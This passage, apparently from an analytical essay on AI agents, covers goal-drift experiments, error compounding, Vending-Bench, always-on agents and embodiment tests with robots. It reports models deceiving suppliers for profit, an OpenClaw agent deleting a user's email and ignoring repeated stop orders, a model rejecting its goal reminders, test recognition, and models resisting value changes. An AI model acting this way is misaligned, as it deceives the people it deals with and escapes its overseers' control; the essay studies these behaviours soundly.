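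Much of the drift therefore depended on the prompt's wording, and some of it may not have been a failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal under the plain prompt, with scores above 0.9. A human manager who had only been told to make money, and then read many emails about poisoned groundwater, might reasonably conclude that the firm's priorities had changed.

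In a harder test, the agent had to pursue profit first, to fund later environmental work, and then switch to low emissions once the fund reached a certain size. Even with the stronger prompt, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially, and they drifted more after a longer first phase. Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. The models were generally worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

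Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of drift by changing the first phase. When they replaced it with a single token repeated to the same length, drift mostly fell far below its earlier level, so distance from the instruction explains little. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that the models were continuing whatever pattern appeared in their own past behaviour. However, most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and the random strings may have disrupted the agent in other ways.

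A follow-up paper, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea more directly. The researchers put newer models and the older GPT-4o mini into the same simulation with the profit goal. Over 30 steps of pressure, only GPT-4o mini drifted; the others showed essentially no drift. But when the researchers gave the newer models the history of GPT-4o mini drifting over its first 30 steps, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too. Versions that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 reliably returned to the goal. When the history included a switch of goals after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. The others usually named the right goal and spent new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks.

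All these models had the same goal and the same history, so the differences between them come from the models. But a bad history triggered the problem, and a harness can withhold that history. The shop would face this problem if it changed models in the middle of a case and the new model inherited two weeks of careless messages.

These results come from only ten runs per condition, and GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, so they give little idea of how a current flagship would do. In a second simulation, in which agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room, the newer models recovered much better from an inherited history. Menon and colleagues think this may be because the task was simpler. They also expected models that put the system prompt above a user's instructions to resist drift, but found little connection. Qwen3-235B, for example, was among the better models at obeying the system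 prompt but among the worst at resisting drift.

### Carrying out a plan without mistakes

An agent can keep its goal and still fail by making errors along the way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated these execution errors by giving models the knowledge and the plan they needed. The knowledge was a dictionary in the prompt that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common words. The plan came as a word at each turn, and the model only had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

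If a model gets each step right with probability p, and never corrects an error, it completes t steps with probability p^t. The number of steps at which its chance of a perfect run falls to one half is therefore

H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore mean that a model can complete tasks ten times as long.

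In practice, accuracy did not stay constant. Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in the main test, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below one half within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues suspected two causes, the longer context and the model's own earlier mistakes, and separated them by rewriting the history. With all past answers corrected, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as they planted more errors in the history, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Larger models were less affected by length, and those with over 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 with a corrected history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

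Letting the model reason before each answer stopped earlier mistakes from lowering its accuracy. At turn 100, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate with a history full of wrong answers as with a correct one. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting old turns also helped models that did not reason. On ARC-AGI-3, however, models did much better when they kept their earlier work. The results are compatible because a running total can be worked out again from the words, while a theory about an unfamiliar game takes many moves to rebuild.

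Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words a model could add up in a single reply while being right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning, reached no more than six.

The original failure was a gap in how people ran these models rather than an intelligence gap, even though the models had the plan and the knowledge and still failed. A change of settings removed the self-conditioning, and it did so through the model's own reasoning rather than an outside aid such as a calculator. The task is also very narrow. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same family of Qwen3 models and found that a written counter, which only goes up by one, stayed correct where the running total failed. The decline apparently came from combining lookup with addition, not simply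 from keeping a number over many turns.

Models also copy mistakes outside arithmetic. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered hard science questions after a wrong answer had appeared in the conversation, and more than 75% of their errors repeated that answer. The questions had four options, so a wrong answer picked at random would match a single earlier one a third of the time.

Although the findings above suggest that a harness should clean up an agent's history, doing so can make later work less accurate if the error remains in the plan. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents that had just entered a wrong value in a plan, such as the wrong venue for one day of the week, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. When the history included a note that identified the error and gave the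 right value, the new model got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% with an empty note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show the agent entering the right value but left the wrong one in the plan, the new model got 44% right, compared with 50% when they left the history alone.

A second set of tasks varied whether an action had really taken effect and whether a message reported success or failure. Models finished the whole task more often when the message was accurate. If the action had not taken effect, they finished 45% of the time after a message reporting failure and 28% after one reporting success. If it had taken effect, they finished 38% of the time after a failure message and 49% after a success message.

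Most runs in the first set of experiments used all 24 steps, so a higher limit might have changed the results. The experiments also used deliberately altered histories, but agents create the same mismatch on their own. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished, the plan contained a wrong value that an earlier message had confirmed. If the shop's harness recorded a failed booking as successful, the assistant would have no reason to follow up with the courier.

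Harnesses also commonly add a task list and a final check. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may not follow its plan and that a final check may come only after much wasted work. It proposes training a second agent to watch for drift and correct it during the task. But a second model only partly solves the problem unless it has information that the first one lacks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, cites evidence that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably improve and sometimes get worse.

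### Running a vending machine

Most of these tests last minutes. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests models on a job made of easy steps that goes on for months. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, paying a fee of $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and sends a helper to stock the machine and collect the cash. The harness gives it the last 30,000 tokens of its history, a scratchpad and two databases for notes. Each run lasts up to 2,000 messages. The table shows each model's average over five runs and the result of a single attempt by a person, who had five hours.

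| Player | Average final worth | Worst run | Day sales stopped | Day memory filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Person | $844 | $844 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
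| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

The best model beat the person on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. Many failures began when a supplier's email gave a delivery date and the model sent its helper to stock the goods that morning, before they had arrived. A person would have tried again in the afternoon. In its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still being charged, and tried to report it to the FBI as a cybercrime. When the harness kept prompting it to continue its mission, it replied that "the business is dead".

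Backlund and Petersson asked whether such breakdowns happen because the memory is full. They found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day a model's memory filled and the day its sales stopped, and concluded that memory limits were not the cause. But this figure comes from only nine pairs of averages, and removing one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, raises it to 0.81. Even a high correlation would not prove that full memories cause breakdowns, because a model that does little each day fills its memory late and may stop selling for unrelated reasons.

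The other evidence is better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku usually stopped long before its memory filled. GPT-4o mini was tested with 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens of memory and did worse with more. Notes made little difference, as on the long tasks where a scratchpad only slowed open models down. Sonnet wrote itself a summary every day but never read any of them. The transcripts suggest that the model misunderstood one event and then built on the misunderstanding, much like the self-conditioning in the arithmetic test. A reminder of the goal did not help because the model rejected it, but an email that gave the hour of delivery might have.

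Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds complications such as dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. Current models are far better at staying in business. On the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The designers estimate that a good strategy would make about $63,000. The models still fall far short of that, but this seems to be due more to poor business judgment than to losing track of the business.

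A model can even score low because it overthinks. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in a test of running a vending machine for a year. The model recognised the test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Fable 5.2 leads many other benchmarks, so its rank here is poor evidence that it has trouble keeping a goal.

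Sticking firmly to a goal can also cause problems. The three models Andon Labs tested in September all deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. They stuck to the goal of making money at the expense of honesty, which their operator might have cared about more.

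### Agents that start by themselves

The clearest integration gap is that a model can't start work without a scheduler, and companies now sell products that fill it. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that they run on GPT-6 Astra, an existing model, and that each has its own computer in the cloud. Their ability to keep working after the user leaves therefore came from new software rather than a new model. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, set one up in launch week and relied on it increasingly over the next few days.

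Reports of failure are harder to interpret. *OpenAI’s new AI agent has a ‘slow morning’* (2026), in The American Bazaar, describes a Dot stumbling in a live demonstration, but a bad demonstration alone is not enough to identify which part was at fault. An earlier case with OpenClaw, another program for running personal agents, is more informative. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to delete, but to do nothing until she said so. The agent followed this instruction on a small test inbox but began deleting email from her real one, which was large enough to trigger compaction. In a post that Willison reproduces, Yue says the instruction was lost during compaction.

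That much is an integration gap, and it closely resembles the email experiment by Wang and colleagues. But Yue also sent the agent several orders within three minutes to stop, and it went on deleting. Either the harness did not pass her messages to the model until it had finished, which would be a fault in the harness, or the model received them and carried on, which would be a much more worrying fault in the model. Yue had also tried to make the agent less eager beforehand by editing the text that partly determined its initiative. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as having deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its files.

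A timer determines when a model can act, but the model still has to decide whether to act. In the first Vending-Bench, GPT-4o mini did not sell more when Backlund and Petersson removed the $2 fee, although it then had more money. The harness called it every morning, but it tended to get stuck in a loop of waiting for the next day. The shop's assistant could fail in the same way if the scheduler woke it on the twelfth day and it decided to give the supplier a little longer.

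Knowing when to hold back matters as much. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models devise businesses and run them with real money. Faisal (2026) describes the first results, from December, in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All fifteen lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89, by spending little on advertising and selling nothing. Few human businesses make a profit in their first 77 hours, so the losses are weak evidence of incompetence. The models did start and run companies that nobody had designed for them, which is more initiative than critics of their autonomy usually credit them with.

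### Whether a stored goal is a desire

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini hold that agents built on language models can have desires, and that the system stores them. The shop example shows the appeal of this view. The line "customer wants a replacement" represents a situation that does not yet exist, and it combines with stored information about suppliers to produce plans. If the first supplier fails, the line leads the assistant to try a second. Many philosophers think that a desire is whatever plays this part in producing behaviour. On that view, it should not matter that the assistant's desire is in a file, just as it does not matter to Clark and Chalmers that Otto's memory is in a notebook.

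Others reply that a file the model rereads at every call is only an instruction. A person who wants a new washing machine still wants it while asleep, whereas the file does nothing between calls. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a sleeping person's desire does nothing at the time either. It is a brain state that will lead to action in the right circumstances, and a file with a scheduler attached can lead to action in the same way. Without a scheduler, the comparison is less convincing, because the file would have no effect until someone prompted the model.

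A better objection draws on Perrier and Bennett's work. In older designs for artificial agents, a program keeps beliefs, desires and intentions in permanent stores and consults them together whenever it acts. An agent built on a language model has to reconstruct them from whatever text reaches the prompt, so it may describe its goals consistently while acting on something else. In their example, an agent says it never stores personal data while its memory software saves every conversation. On this view, a note that isn't in the prompt when the courier offers Thursday is not functioning as a desire at that moment. A defender could answer that people also forget what they want at the crucial moment, and we don't conclude that they never wanted it. But we might conclude that if they forgot it at most of the decisions that mattered.

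Menon and colleagues designed a test to study drift that also bears on whether an agent's desire is in the file that states its goal. After the agents had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. GPT and Gemini models took up the new goal at once. This fits the idea that the desire is in the file, since editing the file changed it, but it fits equally well with the idea that the model obeys whatever it reads. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, carried on pursuing profit. The profit goal was no longer in their system prompt, so the record of their own past actions must have guided them, and any desire they had was not in the file.

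Arike and colleagues avoid the question by following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who recommends treating a system as having goals whenever this helps predict what it does. They tested only goals that came from a prompt. Models may have others from training, and there is evidence that they sometimes resist changes to their values without a prompt telling them to. A preference like that would be a stronger candidate for a desire than anything in the shop's files, because it would remain if the files were deleted.

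## Whether the lack of a body is a gap in intelligence

The shop's assistant can order a washing machine, but it can't carry one up the stairs. Few people would call that a lack of intelligence. Yet many researchers think that a missing body matters to intelligence, and they mean different things by it:

1. A system needs a body to do physical work.
2. A learner needs a body to learn certain things.
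3. Nothing can think, or mean anything by its words, without a body.

The claim about work is true, but it describes an integration gap, because a robot can supply the body. The claims about learning and thought would make the lack of a body an intelligence gap. If either is right, a model trained without a body lacks something that connecting it to a robot afterwards won't provide.

### How words connect to things

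In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the *symbol grounding problem*. Suppose somebody who knows no English looks up "drum" in an English dictionary. The entry contains only more English words, and so do the entries for those words. At some point a word has to connect to something other than a word, and this connection is its *grounding*. A model trained on text seems to be in the same position as this person. According to *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks went further in 1991, holding that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that internal models of the world merely make it more practical.

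Whether a lack of grounding is an intelligence gap depends on when a word must be linked to its object. If the link is needed only when the word is used, a harness can supply it. For example, when the shop's assistant queries the warehouse, its words "in stock" depend on a number that changes when a machine leaves the shelf. The lack of grounding is then an integration gap, which ordinary tools already partly close. But if the link is needed while the model is learning the word, tools added after training come too late, and the lack of grounding is an intelligence gap.

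Researchers also disagree about whether text alone can provide grounding. According to Ma and Narayanan, the usual view is that it cannot, a position Emily Bender and Alexander Koller defended in 2020. Others, such as Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, think that a model's internal states can come to stand for things in the world even if the model was trained only on text. One reason to take this view seriously is that people with bodies wrote the text, and their writing reflects the structure of the world. Researchers have found, for instance, that language models form internal representations of space and time.

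### What only a body could teach

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, accept that AI systems have matched people at many intellectual tasks without a body, but argue that *general* intelligence cannot emerge without one. One reason they give is that a system can't plan a feasible route unless it understands what makes a route feasible, such as headroom and how much weight a floor can bear. Another is that a sentence is only one interpretation of reality. For example, "Pork belly can be eaten" leaves out that it must be cooked, that some religions forbid it and that some people are allergic to it. A complete list of such conditions would be too long to use.

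Their best example is a ripe banana. Any explanation of why a banana of a certain colour is safe to eat ultimately rests on people having eaten similar ones without harm. That seems right, but people can learn this from others, just as most people know that certain mushrooms are poisonous without having tried them. The example shows that some knowledge has to start with a body, but it doesn't show that everyone who acquires that knowledge needs one.

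Tan and Jaiswal also argue that, since nobody agrees on a test for general intelligence, most discerning researchers won't believe in it until a robot has coped with the real world for a long time. They may well be right about what would persuade researchers, but a system could be intelligent before it persuaded anyone. *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets*, a post from a robotics laboratory at Brown University, rejects Turing's idea that fluent conversation is a sufficient test of intelligence. One can agree with that and still doubt that a body is what's missing.

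As experimental evidence for the claim about learning, *Position* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) cites a 1963 study by Richard Held and Alan Hein in which one kitten controlled the movement of a carousel while another could only watch. Both received the same visual input, but only the active kitten developed normal vision. Paolo and colleagues conclude that bodily interaction shapes the mind. But both kittens had bodies, and the passive one lacked control over what it saw. The study therefore supports a need for interaction, and a program can interact with its surroundings without limbs.

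Paolo and colleagues largely accept this, because they use "embodied" very broadly. They count an intelligent network router as embodied, since it senses traffic, acts on it and learns from the result. Ma and Narayanan use the word only for presence in physical space, so they would call the same router a grounded agent without a body. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "embodied" means. When Paolo and colleagues explain what language models lack, they mostly complain that the models don't change with experience. This is the gap in continual learning again, and giving a physical body to a model with fixed weights would not close it.

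### Stephen Hawking and the agent on the internet

Chen and colleagues think that language models already have general intelligence. Johnson reports their response to the objection that these models lack bodies. They point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and that his physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They also mention that an octopus can control eight arms independently. People can't do that, but nobody considers them less intelligent as a result.

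Hawking, however, grew up able to walk and handle things, and his illness took away movement but not sight or hearing. His case shows that someone can go on thinking at the highest level after losing nearly all motor control, which is a problem for the view that intelligence consists in skilled movement. It doesn't show that someone could learn to think that way without ever having had a working body. People who have been unable to move their limbs since birth would be a better example, although they too have senses that a text-only model lacks.

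Ma and Narayanan give a more careful argument that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. From five well-known definitions of intelligence, they extract four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. Prediction doesn't need grounding, since models learned to predict language from statistics. Motivation does, because an agent has to rank some states of the world above others. To understand causes, an agent has to act and observe what changes, and to learn from experience it needs both a ranking and feedback. A digital environment with consistent rules can provide all this, as it did for the programs that taught themselves chess and Go.

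Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that their conclusion depends on what they list as part of intelligence. They understand intelligence as mastery of one's own environment, so they leave out a feel for physical things, which an agent that lives on the internet has no use for. Tan and Jaiswal would include it. Ma and Narayanan's own example of an agent that earns money online also relies on a human body, because a cooperative human transfers funds and proves to websites that a person is present. The human contributes no ideas, so the reasoning is still the agent's.

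They also concede that they expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, and that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition. If so, the claim about learning is true in practice, though false in principle. Researchers can test the practical part with robots. If some things can be learned only with a body, a model trained without one should keep failing at tasks that depend on them, however well engineers connect it to a robot.

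### People and models at the same controls

Many robots use two models. A language model decides what to do, and a *vision-language-action model*, trained on robot data, turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested only the language model, using a small wheeled robot with a tray and no arms that was too simple to need a vision-language-action model. The language model could tell the robot to drive a certain distance, turn, take a photograph, send a message or go to a point on a map. The robot's own software avoided obstacles. Three people did the same tasks with the same tools through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout of the building in advance.

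| Task | Best result by any model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Find packages near the exit | 100% | 100% |
| Say which package contains butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken the butter | 20% | 67% |
| Reach the kitchen in steps of at most 4 metres | 60% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

The best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%, and the people averaged 95%. Since people did well with these tools, the interface can't explain most of the models' failures. Some failures were in spatial reasoning. Models tried to go straight to the kitchen, ignoring walls, and Sharrock and colleagues attribute the 60% to luck, because the robot sometimes drifted round the corner after repeated failed attempts. Other failures were in perception, such as when a model missed the label about keeping the contents cold.

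The failures to wait had little to do with bodies. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove to its charger six seconds later. The shop's assistant makes the same mistake when it books Thursday before hearing from the customer. The prompt told the models that everyone was very busy and that they should ask questions only if necessary, which may have encouraged them to leave. Each model had only five attempts per task, and all date from 2025.

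At least one problem was an integration gap. Models sent the robot towards stairs until someone told them it had wheels, and then they avoided stairs. Even so, they couldn't always tell stairs from a ramp, and one drove the robot over the edge while moving closer to photograph the stairs.

By contrast, people also failed when they used the model's controls for Anthropic's robot dog. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 connect to the sensors of a four-legged robot that could already walk, and write programs to steer it, track its path and recognise a beach ball. Opus took under 10 minutes in total on the four tasks that two teams of Anthropic employees had both finished in August 2025. The employees weren't roboticists. The team with help from an older Claude model had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it had taken 361.

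The last task was to bring the ball back. Opus got the robot behind the ball but knocked the ball off course. People using a controller could nudge the ball back after some practice, because they saw each error and corrected it at once. But the employees who tried to write a program to do this failed, as Opus did, so much of the difficulty lay in having to write the corrections in advance. A researcher with more robotics experience succeeded, and Ilie and colleagues think a current Claude model probably could too, with more time and a better harness.

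### Motor control and speed

The best evidence about interfaces comes from *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), which gave the same models several ways to control the same robots. A model could set the joint forces itself, write a program to set them, train a small network by trial and error, or send commands to a ready-made controller that handled movement.

Language models are too slow to control a legged robot directly in real time. Keeping one upright takes about 83 commands a second, and the models produced between 0.2 and 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. The researchers therefore paused the simulation while a model worked out its next command. Even with unlimited time, no model got a humanoid to stand up from the floor, so motor control is a separate failure from speed.

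However, it is a poor guide to what models lack compared with people. Nobody could stand up by typing in the force for each of 29 joints. People leave this to parts of the nervous system that they can't inspect, and a ready-made walking controller does much the same job for a robot. With such a controller, the models could steer a four-legged robot through simple surroundings. Under the rule that a part may supply a means of acting but not the reasoning in question, the controller counts as a part, so the failure without it is an integration gap. Brooks would object that the controller contains the intelligence, which makes it unclear what the language model would contribute.

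Berman and colleagues tested whether language models could control a robot arm. When the models moved the gripper themselves, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks. They did far better when a vision-language-action model proposed each movement and they could accept or change it. But all of them did worse than the vision-language-action model on its own, because they overruled good proposals. The researchers then set three new tasks at which the vision-language-action model always failed. Several language models did better, and Claude Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. The language models helped by recognising that a practised movement was wrong for the situation.

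By November 2026 models were doing much more with a humanoid. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, a 2026 report by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covers ten tasks with a simulated robot that has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models ran in the kind of harness that programmers use for coding. Each model had five practice attempts per task, then ten scored attempts in new rooms, and could carry over only the notes and code it had written.

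| Model | Successes in 100 attempts | Score with partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a moving cart. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes went into the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. A model that can add on an abacus knows that laundry goes in the drum, so these look like failures to grasp and place things. The improvement since July may come partly from the interface as well as the models, because the two tests set different tasks and gave different kinds of practice.

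The failures with soft objects may not last. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports tests by the robotics company XDOF on real two-armed robots. The tests covered 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6% of attempts. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2%. The newer model could tie a knot. It could also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts.

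Astra's success is also a problem for the claim about meaning. Its weights are the same whether or not it has a robot. If it means something by "key" when it presses the right one on the piano, then either the word already had a meaning or the camera and hands gave it one. In the second case, the lack of grounding was an integration gap. Someone could answer that the word still means nothing to the model, but then no behaviour would count as evidence of meaning, and the claim would also apply to robots with bodies of their own.

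### Perception and spatial reasoning

Berman and colleagues also investigated why models still failed when they had good control of movement. Most visual aids, such as colouring the picture by distance, made little difference, but two simple ones helped a lot. A compass reading improved navigation for every model, and a movable marker that reported the distance to whatever it pointed at raised Mythos Preview's success rate on ten arm tasks from 6% to 32%. The models could see well enough but didn't know which way they were facing or how far away things were.

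People get this information from the inner ear, from two eyes and from a sense of where their limbs are. A compass therefore seems more like a missing sense than a substitute for thinking, and the part of the failure that it removed was an integration gap. But no model could steer a real robot dog once round an office corridor with any harness the researchers tried. Models went past turnings, or carried on as if they had turned when they hadn't. Grok 4.1 Fast headed for a reflection of its target in a glass door. On a hard simulated course, where the model had a map and only had to write out the moves in advance, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 finished once, even after twenty practice runs. This result is the best candidate for an intelligence gap in these tests, though all the models tested are older than GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams,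 2026) describes Astra's launch as a jump in spatial reasoning.

Models have also become better at using what they see. When Berman and colleagues replaced the camera picture with a written description, older Claude models improved, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports tests of GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded 25% of the time in a set-up where it chose among ready-made movements from text descriptions. It succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test where it acted directly on camera images, compared with 30% for a conventional control program. So a more abstract interface isn't always better. The result supports Tan and Jaiswal's point that a description is only part of reality, but the model that succeeded with camera images was still a language model.

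新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a comparison of four leading models in one harness, which found a similar division of strengths. The language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and spatial understanding, but all four did worse than the specialised model Paimon at jobs like opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. When prompted to grip the handles, it lifted the pot steadily with both hands.

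A handle makes it possible to lift the pot, and psychologists call such a possibility for action an *affordance*. Paolo and colleagues think that only an embodied agent can learn affordances. The pot example gives this view some support, since a person would not have needed the hint. But the hint was a single sentence, and the model's training data surely included text about pot handles. The model seems to have had the information but failed to apply it when the pot was in front of it.

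A body doesn't remove the need for memory either. In the same tests, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts with its full harness, but in only two when the harness left out the history. In the other two, it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same failed movement. Berman and colleagues found that shortening the history hardly affected most models, but their shortened version kept the first ten turns and at least the last six. For short jobs like these, a robot apparently needs to remember little more than what it has just tried.

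### Models trained for robots

Developers can also train a model on robot data. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had handled car parts with 96% success. This result doesn't favour either side by itself. People who think a learner needs a body can say that the model improved only after it received the experience of bodies. Their opponents can say that an ordinary network learned from recordings, which are data like any other. The result also doesn't show whether the model understands anything better than before. It may have learned just one skill, as a model does when its developers teach it to use Excel.

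It therefore matters which models had such training, but developers don't always say. Ilie and colleagues state that Anthropic had made no concerted effort to improve its models at robotics, so what Opus 4.7 could do with the robot dog is fairly good evidence of what general training can teach. The newest models are harder to judge. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robots, ranks two language models above every specialised robot model. It rates GPT-6.2 Astra 382 points higher than the model's coding scores would predict, which makes its odds of beating a rival about nine times the predicted odds. Playground suspects that the laboratories are training their models specifically for robots, but it can't confirm this from public results. The models are still slow and expensive. On the hardest tasks of one test with real robots, the best language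 model finished one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115.

The claim about learning predicts that experience of a body will teach a model things it can't get from text, and these should help even when no robot is present. Butter-Bench tested Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained to reason about physical situations. It averaged 27%, against 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and did no better at spatial planning. Sharrock and colleagues infer that this training doesn't improve practical intelligence. But Google did not disclose which Gemini model it had started from, and the response times suggest the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Butter-Bench may have compared a small model with the training to a large one without it.

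A fairer comparison would start with identical copies of one model. Developers would train one copy on a robot's sensor data and commands, and another on the same amount of ordinary text, then ask both whether a washing machine will fit round a landing. A third copy could train on video of the same robot without its commands. If only the copy trained with the commands improved, that would repeat the result of the kitten experiment in a learner with no body of its own.
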